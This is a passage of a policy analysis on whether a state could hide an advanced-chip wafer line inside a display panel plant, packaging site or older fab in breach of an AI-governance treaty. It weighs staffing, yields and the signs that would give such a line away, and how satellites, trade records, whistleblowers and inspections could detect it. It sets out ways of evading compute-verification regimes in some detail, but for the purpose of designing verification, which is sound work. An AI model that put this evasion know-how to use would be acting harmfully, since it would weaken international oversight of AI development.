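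A panel plant that packages chips still needs finished dies, which only a wafer line can make. Good packaging can make weaker dies more useful by joining several together. Even so, *The $100 Billion Question* (2026), an analysis by the chip teardown firm TechInsights, pairs better packaging with a doubling of wafer output at Chinese chipmakers such as SMIC. A packaging site could become the second stage of a covert supply chain, and inspectors could check for this by comparing the dies that arrive with the packages that leave.

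### What display staff already know

Even a small wafer line needs a sizeable workforce because it runs day and night. If a line had 150 tools and each technician looked after five, it would need 30 technicians on duty and 120 across four shifts. With engineers, facilities staff and supervisors, the total would probably be 200 to 400. A large panel plant employs thousands of people, some of whom could do the work with little preparation.

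Facilities staff, who run the air handling, pure water, gases and waste treatment, are the easiest to transfer. Display and logic fabs use many of the same hazardous gases. Logic fabs need higher purity and some additional chemicals, but a crew that can run a Gen 8.5 display plant safely already has the skills that are hardest to learn.

Display maintenance technicians would know vacuum pumps, power supplies and robots in general but would have to learn each wafer tool separately. Toolmakers normally teach this in their own courses and send engineers for difficult repairs. A covert line could not openly ask for either, so its technicians would have to learn from people who had worked on the same models elsewhere.

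A process engineer is responsible for one type of step, such as plasma etching, and adjusts its recipe until the results are right. The physics is the same on glass, so a good display engineer would have a head start over a new graduate. But logic chips have far tighter tolerances, and some steps, including epitaxy and atomic-layer deposition, would be new to most display engineers.

Lithography engineers have more to learn. They know focus, exposure and distortion from display work, but have hardly any experience of correcting a mask for the way light spreads around tiny features, dividing a layer among several exposures or aligning layers to within a nanometre or two, all of which advanced wafers require.

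Integration engineers decide how the process steps fit together, and yield engineers find out why chips fail. Display plants have people with the same titles, but they work on processes with roughly 4 to 10 masks, compared with about 80 for advanced logic. Very little of what they know about particular faults would apply to logic chips.

| Role | Value of display experience | Rough time to retrain |
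|---|---|---|
| Facilities | High | Weeks to a few months |
| Equipment maintenance | Moderate to high | 3–12 months for each tool family |
| Process | Moderate | 1–2 years |
| Lithography | Low to moderate | 2–3 years |
| Integration and yield | Low | 3–5 years or more |

These times are estimates, and they assume that experienced people are there to teach. As one benchmark, TSMC sent hundreds of newly hired American engineers to Taiwan for 12 to 18 months before they worked in its Arizona fab, even though they were joining a mature process with expert colleagues.

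### Where chip companies find their experts

Some display workers move to chip companies. Korean newspapers reported in the early 2020s that Samsung was transferring some staff from its closing LCD lines to its chip division. But those workers joined one of the world's largest chipmakers, where they could learn from experienced colleagues. There is no well-documented case of display engineers building an advanced logic process largely on their own.

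Hefei's experience suggests that even panel makers' backers do not expect panel makers to make logic chips. When the city wanted a fab to make driver chips for BOE's panels, it founded Nexchip in 2015 with Powerchip, a Taiwanese chipmaker that supplied the technology and key staff. The city turned to a chipmaker even though BOE had thousands of engineers nearby and driver chips are decades behind AI processors in line width.

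SMIC's rise depended on recruits as well. The AI Futures Project credits Liang Mong-song, who had worked at TSMC and Samsung, and the engineers who came with him. In a letter that became public in December 2020, Liang wrote that a team of more than 2,000 engineers had taken the company from 28 nanometres to 7 in about three years. A line that copied a finished process could skip some of that work, but a handful of converted display engineers would still be far too few.

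The Shenzhen EUV project followed a similar pattern. Reuters was told that the project would have been nearly impossible without ASML veterans, whom recruiters attracted with signing bonuses starting at 3 million to 5 million yuan. About 100 recent graduates worked alongside them, taking apart and reassembling components. A few experts and many trainees can apparently make a lot of progress, and a panel plant could provide trainees better prepared than most graduates.

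New fabs take years to start, even for companies like TSMC and Rapidus that have open access to toolmakers and can advertise for staff. TSMC began building in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production at the end of 2024. During that time it postponed its schedule, blaming a shortage of workers skilled in installing equipment, and flew in technicians from Taiwan. Rapidus, which started in 2022 without a process of its own, sent about 150 engineers to work with IBM in Albany, New York. Its pilot line began operating in April 2025, and it planned mass production for 2027.

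### The shortage of people who can raise yield

Display engineers could keep most of the machines on a logic line running once someone else had made the process stable, but they could not stabilize it themselves. Simple arithmetic shows why their success with panels is weak evidence that they could make logic chips.

Suppose each step ruins one item in a thousand, independently of the others. An LCD array process of about 100 steps would then yield 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 90 per cent, while a logic process of 1,000 steps would yield 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. To match the LCD yield, the average logic step could ruin only one item in ten thousand, while working on features about a hundred times finer than those in a display.

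The AI Futures Project points out that a less experienced team may not be able to tell whether a fault came from the lithography scanner or from another part of the process. A wafer takes about three months to go through the line, so a team that waited for finished chips before each correction would get only about four attempts a year. Engineers shorten the cycle by testing parts of the process separately and starting new batches every week, but they need experience to choose the right tests. A line of 1,000 wafers a month also produces far less data to learn from than a big fab.

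Even SMIC, China's best chipmaker, struggles with yields on advanced chips. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) found that SMIC could make a smartphone processor on its newest process without EUV, but expected low yields for much larger data-centre chips. American Affairs, a policy journal, describes SMIC's yields on Huawei's most advanced designs as often low and inconsistent, because SMIC is pushing ASML's machines beyond what they were designed to do. If SMIC struggles even with thousands of specialists, a hidden line run by display engineers could easily spend its first years below the 10 per cent yield assumed in the least favourable output estimate.

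If a state can transfer experienced engineers from an existing 7-nanometre fab, perhaps 50 to 100 of them could lead a few hundred retrained display workers in making logic chips, provided they had the full recipe from their old plant and the same models of tool. That estimate is rough, but it suggests that a state could assemble enough engineers. China, Taiwan and South Korea have both the panel plants and the engineers. Japan has the plants and the toolmakers but much less recent experience of advanced logic.

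A treaty that reduced the output of advanced chips could make engineers who know how to raise yield easier to recruit. Some of them would lose their jobs, and it would be unsurprising if they looked for work in the panel industry.

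## Whether a wafer line could stay hidden in a panel plant

A violator with a suitable building, a few scanners and enough engineers would still have to keep the line secret for years, because a new line makes few working chips at first. Foreign analysts can study satellite images and trade records without the host's permission, but to see inside a cleanroom they need its consent or a treaty that requires access. Harack, Trager and colleagues call these two approaches unilateral and cooperative verification in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They find every tool imperfect and advise states to combine several.

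Whether a wafer line could stay hidden depends on the site, so this section considers three display plants and, for comparison, an older chip fab. Each line is assumed to start 1,000 wafers a month unless otherwise stated.

### Signs of a wafer line

The wafer line would draw about 5 to 10 megawatts if each wafer takes 4 to 7 megawatt-hours, a range that allows for the inefficiency of a small line. A large working panel plant probably draws more than 100 megawatts, so the extra load would be hard to tell from normal changes in demand.

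Exhaust is weak evidence of a hidden wafer line, because both kinds of plant release traces of the same fluorinated gases. Finding hafnium compounds, resist for 193-nanometre light or the gases used to grow crystalline silicon would be more revealing, because panel makers have no ordinary use for them.

Tool purchases are the clearest sign of a hidden wafer line. The line needs roughly 150 machines, including immersion scanners, epitaxy chambers and high-temperature annealers that no panel process uses.

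Satellite images are much less useful for finding a wafer line in a panel plant than for finding data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program that searches satellite images for data centres. It found every one above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Data centres stand out because their cooling equipment is unusually large for the building. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. Panel plants are far larger than that threshold and run day and night, so neither cooling towers nor a constant electrical load would look odd.

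### A small line in a working Gen 10.5 plant

The only changes visible from above would be, at most, a few gas tanks or exhaust stacks for a small wafer line, and panel makers add those during ordinary upgrades.

Trade records could show more, because an immersion scanner addressed to a panel plant would be very hard to explain. Other wafer tools might be easier to explain, since some display companies do work on silicon. BOE, for example, makes tiny OLED screens for headsets in Kunming, on silicon wafers instead of glass. But a chip fab normally makes the transistors under those screens, so the display company needs tools only for the later steps.

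The 200 to 400 people on the wafer line would share changing rooms and corridors with thousands of panel workers. Television makers also send auditors to their panel suppliers. Many people would therefore know that part of the plant was closed to them, but few would know why.

This plant is good cover against satellites, but an inspector who got into the closed area would recognise a wafer line within minutes from its sealed pods, overhead vehicles and small loading ports.

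### An idle Gen 8.5 plant under refit

An idle panel plant has more free floor space than a working one, and no vehicles carrying glass that would shake the lithography scanners. It might hold a line that processes 10,000 wafers a month, which would draw roughly 50 megawatts or more.

A wafer line would be difficult to hide in a panel plant that is supposed to be idle. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists satellite imagery and electricity monitoring as ways to verify that a chip fab has shut down, and both would work on a display plant. Some power use is normal, because an owner may keep the air handling on to protect a cleanroom that is for sale. But standby power stays fairly level, while a new line's demand climbs for months as tools start up. Satellite images would also show workers and chemical deliveries returning, but no trucks bringing glass.

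Trade records would show display machines leaving for resale or scrap and wafer tools arriving. The owner could plausibly explain this as a refit for newer screens or for packaging, because many old plants are being converted that way, but the explanation would lose credibility if the refit took too long. BOE needed about thirteen months to get from the first tools to mass production at its newest OLED plant, so an owner still "refitting" after three years, with nothing to sell, would attract attention.

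Fewer bystanders would work at the site, but former employees and local suppliers would know that the panel business had stopped, and an inspector would find no display line. Of the four sites, this one has the weakest cover once the refit should have ended.

### A former display plant declared as a packaging site

A packaging site has a legitimate reason to receive silicon wafers, since finished chips arrive on them. Some packagers also make silicon interposers, slabs of silicon with fine wiring that link a processor to its memory. Making them uses wafer scanners, etchers, deposition chambers, copper baths and polishing machines. Legitimate packaging work could therefore explain most of what satellite images and freight records would show of a wafer line hidden at such a site.

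Packaging work would still not explain a few of a wafer line's tools. Interposer wires are usually several hundred nanometres wide, so a packager does not need immersion scanners. It also does not need epitaxy chambers or anneals above 1,000 °C. The packager's engineers would know this, so they are more useful witnesses than display workers.

The weakness of this cover is that inspectors would already be on site, because the draft treaty's Article VI covers packaging. They could compare the number of dies with the number of packages. If a site packages 300,000 processors a month, or 3.6 million a year, a hidden line with a 30 per cent yield would add 227,000 good dies a year, or 6 per cent. Careful inspectors should notice a discrepancy of that size. The count would miss dies sent elsewhere for packaging, and inspectors would depend on checks at the gate to find those.

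### An older chip fab

A fab that openly makes 28-nanometre chips on 300 mm wafers already has the right floors, gases, engineers and handling system, and most types of tool. It also has immersion scanners, which it needs for its declared production. Satellite images would show a chip fab, consistent with what the owner declares. Buying a few better etchers or deposition chambers would look like an ordinary upgrade.

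Output figures would not prove whether a fab was secretly making advanced wafers either. An advanced wafer needs about 80 exposures, compared with 45 for an older one, so 1,000 advanced wafers take as much scanner time as some 1,800 older ones. In a fab that starts 40,000 wafers a month, that is between 4 and 5 per cent of capacity, and a quiet month for orders could also explain a drop in output of that size. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests that inspectors use floor area and the number of lithography machines to work out the most chips a fab could make. That limits how large a violation could be, but a fab can break the rules while producing well below its maximum.

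Most operators move sealed pods and would not need to know what was in them. The engineers who run the process would know, and there might be only 50 to 100 of them.

Walking through the cleanroom would not help inspectors much, because every machine would belong there. They would have to examine masks, recipes and wafers. *Verification methods* proposes sampling chips partway through production, though mainly to check that they contain required safeguards. Inspectors could also use an electron microscope to measure the wire spacing on those samples. The tightest wires repeat roughly every 90 nanometres on a 28-nanometre chip and every 40 on a 7-nanometre-class chip, so one well-chosen wafer could expose the line.

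| Site | Satellite images | Trade records | Staff reports | Inspector's visit | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working Gen 10.5 plant | Almost nothing | Wafer tools at a panel plant | Many bystanders, few insiders | Obvious if every room is open | Small screens on silicon |
| Idle Gen 8.5 plant | Activity without glass deliveries | Display tools out, wafer tools in | Few bystanders | Obvious | Refit or sale |
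| Packaging site | Almost nothing | Only a few tools look wrong | Well-informed bystanders | Clear, with a count of dies | Packaging |
| Older chip fab | Nothing | Looks like an upgrade | A small group of insiders | Needs wafer samples | Older chips |

### Huawei-linked fabs and the SMIC bridge

The closest precedents come from Chinese companies working around American export controls. Many of those controls depend on the Entity List, a register of organisations that suppliers may not sell to without a licence. A company on the list therefore has a reason to buy tools through an unlisted company.

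Bloomberg reported in 2023 that an American industry association had warned of a network of chip plants Huawei was acquiring and building under other companies' names. In 2025, the *Financial Times* used satellite images to report on Huawei-linked plants in Shenzhen. The buildings were visible even though their ownership was disputed.

Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) traced part of this network in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, a report for the research firm SemiAnalysis. Pengjin High-Tech, an unlisted start-up in gallium-nitride chips, was building a cleanroom across the street from PXW, a listed maker of advanced logic. Pengjin could import nearly all the Western tools that PXW could not. Disguising the owners evidently did not hide the scale of the purchases. Patel and colleagues estimated that the whole network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign wafer tools in 2024, which would make it the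 world's fourth-largest buyer.

Patel and colleagues also describe two SMIC fabs joined by a bridge, with an automated overhead track that carries wafers between them. One fab is on the Entity List and makes advanced logic for AI chips. The other is allowed to import equipment because it officially runs only older processes. They conclude that the two are in effect one fab, and infer from the layout that wafers from the listed fab are processed on the other fab's tools. The inference is reasonable, because a company has little reason to build such a track unless it plans to move wafers on it.

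Because of the bridge, inspectors should count every building a wafer can reach without passing a checkpoint as part of the same site. Patel and colleagues also warn that a company can have tools delivered to a warehouse and later move them into any fab. They want exporters to assume that nobody can control how a tool is used once it is in China. SemiAnalysis was arguing for tighter controls, and a treaty that let inspectors check serial numbers on site could give more control over tools than this assumption allows.

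### Whether the older fab is the better cover

None of these cases involved a display plant, although China has most of the world's large ones and Huawei had good reason to look for cover. Companies that could choose their cover put chip production next to other chip production. A violator might accept the high costs and low yields that SMIC appears to get at such sites. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, cites estimates that SMIC's 5-nanometre-class process costs 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's and has yields as low as 20 per cent.

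The precedents are limited because Huawei and SMIC had to get past foreign licensing offices, had their own government's support, and did not face inspectors with a right of entry. They are also schemes that outsiders discovered, so they cannot show how a successful one works.

Under a treaty, an older fab that makes 28-nanometre chips would probably be on the inspectors' list from the first day, while a panel plant might never appear on it. If inspectors examined every chip fab closely but nobody tracked tools, the panel plant would be the better hiding place. But if the treaty did track tools, the panel plant would need about 150 suspicious deliveries and the older fab only a few.

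*The Closing Window* (2026) urges governments to let chipmaking equipment spread only to places likely to comply with later verification. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a register of the components most important to frontier chip production, with audits of the companies that supply them. Under rules like these, an older fab would provide better cover than a newer one.

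The most worrying site may be a fab just outside the draft treaty's definition of advanced chips, which covers 28 nanometres and below. Chipmakers already used immersion scanners at 40 nanometres, so a 40-nanometre fab could have many useful wafer tools and still, on a narrow reading of the draft, be left off the inspectors' list, as a panel plant would be.

### Design checks and challenge inspections

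In nuclear safeguards, inspectors check that a facility matches the plans its operator gave them, a process called design information verification. Baker suggests using it in declared chip fabs to find secret rooms. It would also suit panel plants well, because a square cleanroom big enough for a small wafer line would be about 71 metres on a side, and an owner could not easily leave that off a floor plan. The owner might label it as storage, though, so inspectors would still have to look inside.

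The method works only at plants that have handed over plans. For other sites, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lets a party demand a challenge inspection when it suspects a violation. Surprise matters less than in some other fields, because nobody can remove 150 machines overnight. The difficulty is getting a government to request one. The Chemical Weapons Convention has provided for challenge inspections since 1997, but no member requested one in its first 25 years.

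A host may also refuse. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that a treaty can define refusal as a violation in itself, and that nuclear verifiers may treat it as a sign of a more serious violation.

Scher and colleagues cite another precedent, the 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles. It allowed inspectors to stay at the gates of certain factories for up to thirteen years, where they could weigh and sometimes X-ray any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. Inspectors at the gate of a panel plant would catch tools coming in more easily than chips going out. A lithography scanner fills many large crates, but a month's output of 1,000 wafers fits into 40 pods, each small enough for one person to carry.

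According to Baker's review of the nuclear record, the strongest widely used inspection system of each kind has had no known major failure, but inspectors have seldom found secret sites by themselves. The International Atomic Energy Agency has investigated undeclared facilities in four countries. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it acted mainly or entirely on tips from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, it had special powers after the Gulf War. Nearly all of these cases were in countries that had not accepted the agency's stronger inspection rules, so the record may understate what inspectors can find under a better agreement.

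Scher and Thiergart rate both fab inspections and intelligence gathering on unregistered fabs as highly feasible within a year. The rating assumes political will like that of the United States after the 11 September 2001 attacks. It means only that the technology exists and does not measure the chance of catching a violator.

### Staff who might talk

Scher and Thiergart think international rules with whistleblower programmes may be enough to detect a covert chip supply chain. Baker and colleagues are more cautious. In discussing rules for data centres, they treat whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence as three separate layers of verification. They call the effectiveness of all three unclear, because whistleblowing depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices, and interviews depend on how well those people lie. They rank satellite images and public sources lower still,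 as supplements.

The chance that an insider reports the line depends heavily on staff loyalty. Suppose 300 people know about it and each has the same independent chance p of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)³⁰⁰. If p is 0.5 per cent, this is 78 per cent a year. If p is 0.1 per cent, it is 26 per cent a year, or 59 per cent over three years. With only 100 insiders, as an older fab might have, and p at 0.5 per cent, the annual chance is 39 per cent. Assuming independence favours the inspectors, since a state would choose its staff for reliability and could frighten all of them at once.

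*Verification methods* recommends offering whistleblowers protection, anonymous channels and money. It cites the American securities regulator, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information. It also warns that a determined state might stop its employees from contacting anyone, and suggests regular in-person interviews as a partial answer.

Inspectors could also track experts. Scher and Thiergart estimate that between hundreds and thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI, chip design or chip fabrication, and a covert advanced fab would need some of them. If 50 experienced process engineers left known fabs for a panel maker, inspectors would have reason to ask why. The hires would be only weak evidence of a covert fab, because panel makers are openly expanding into chips and packaging.

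The AI Futures Project writes in *additional research for plan a* that its team members had different intuitions about covert AI projects and that it remains substantially uncertain about its estimates.

### Glass bought and panels sold

Nuclear inspectors compare the material a plant receives with what it ships, stores and discards. A panel plant would allow a similar check with glass:

expected panels = sheets bought × panels per sheet × yield

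If a Gen 10.5 plant buys 90,000 sheets a month, cuts six 75-inch panels from each and has a yield of 95 per cent, it should ship 513,000 panels a month. The sheet and panel counts would come from outside the plant, because a few glassmakers supply nearly all the large sheets and television makers keep records of what they buy.

Comparing declared output with glass sales would expose an idle plant whose operator claimed it was running. A Gen 8.5 plant with a declared output of 120,000 sheets a month would need 660,000 square metres of glass a month, and no glassmaker would have sold an idle plant that much.

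Glass accounting can reveal a fictitious display business, but it would reveal almost nothing about chips made alongside a real one. A small wafer line would take up space that could otherwise process about 1,800 to 3,600 sheets of glass a month, or 10,000 to 20,000 panels. If inspectors knew the yield only to within two percentage points, their estimate could be wrong by nearly 11,000 panels. More importantly, honest accounts would still balance, because an owner that made room for a wafer line would buy less glass and sell fewer panels.

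Nobody seems to have tested this on panel makers. In the verification literature, Baker comes closest, suggesting that inspectors monitor what suppliers sell to fabs. *Verification methods* notes that customs data can help with that. But the data do not cover machines made and sold within one country, which is a growing gap in China.

### What a delivery of chip tools proves

Tool deliveries are the best remote evidence in three of the four cases, but they are weaker evidence than they were when display plants had little to do with chips. Chip companies now regularly turn these plants into packaging sites, so a wafer tool at one of them is often routine.

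Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. It gives the probability that a plant is a cover site (C) and not an innocent one (I), given some evidence (E):

P(C | E) = P(E | C) × P(C) / [P(E | C) × P(C) + P(E | I) × P(I)]

The numbers that follow are assumptions, chosen only to illustrate the effect. Suppose the world has 200 working and former panel plants and one of them hides a wafer line, so P(C) is 0.5 per cent. Analysts have a 90 per cent chance of noticing wafer tools arriving there. In the past, 1 per cent of innocent plants would have received such tools in a given year. The probability that a plant with wafer tools was a cover site would then have been:

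0.9 × 0.005 / (0.9 × 0.005 + 0.01 × 0.995) = 31 per cent

If 15 per cent of plants with no hidden wafer line now receive wafer tools because they are becoming packaging sites, the same delivery implies only a 3 per cent probability that a plant has a hidden line. Analysts would have 30 false alarms instead of about two.

| Evidence | Chance at a cover site | Chance at an innocent plant | Probability of a cover site, if 1 plant in 200 is one | If 1 in 2,000 |
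|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer tools, conversions rare | 90% | 1% | 31% | 4% |
| Wafer tools, conversions common | 90% | 15% | 3% | 0.3% |
| Wafer tools, no conversion announced | 90% | 2% | 18% | 2% |
| An immersion scanner | 50% | 0.2% | 56% | 11% |

The last row assumes that analysts would miss half of all hidden immersion scanners, because some would come from stock already in the country. A report of an immersion scanner would still be much stronger evidence than a report of wafer tools in general, since packaging sites use some wafer tools but do not need immersion scanners. A customs form that mentions only "semiconductor equipment" is therefore of little use to inspectors.

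A 3 per cent probability that a plant hides a wafer line is too low to justify an accusation, but it may justify a visit. Inspectors would have to visit about 31 such plants to find one hidden line. New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side 18 inspections a year, so 31 visits would be demanding but not unreasonable.

A treaty could shorten that list by requiring owners to announce conversions in advance. If only 2 per cent of innocent plants then received wafer tools without notice, as in the third row, inspectors would have about five plants to visit. The rule would not catch an owner who announced a packaging site and put a wafer line inside it, but inspectors would already be counting dies at that site.
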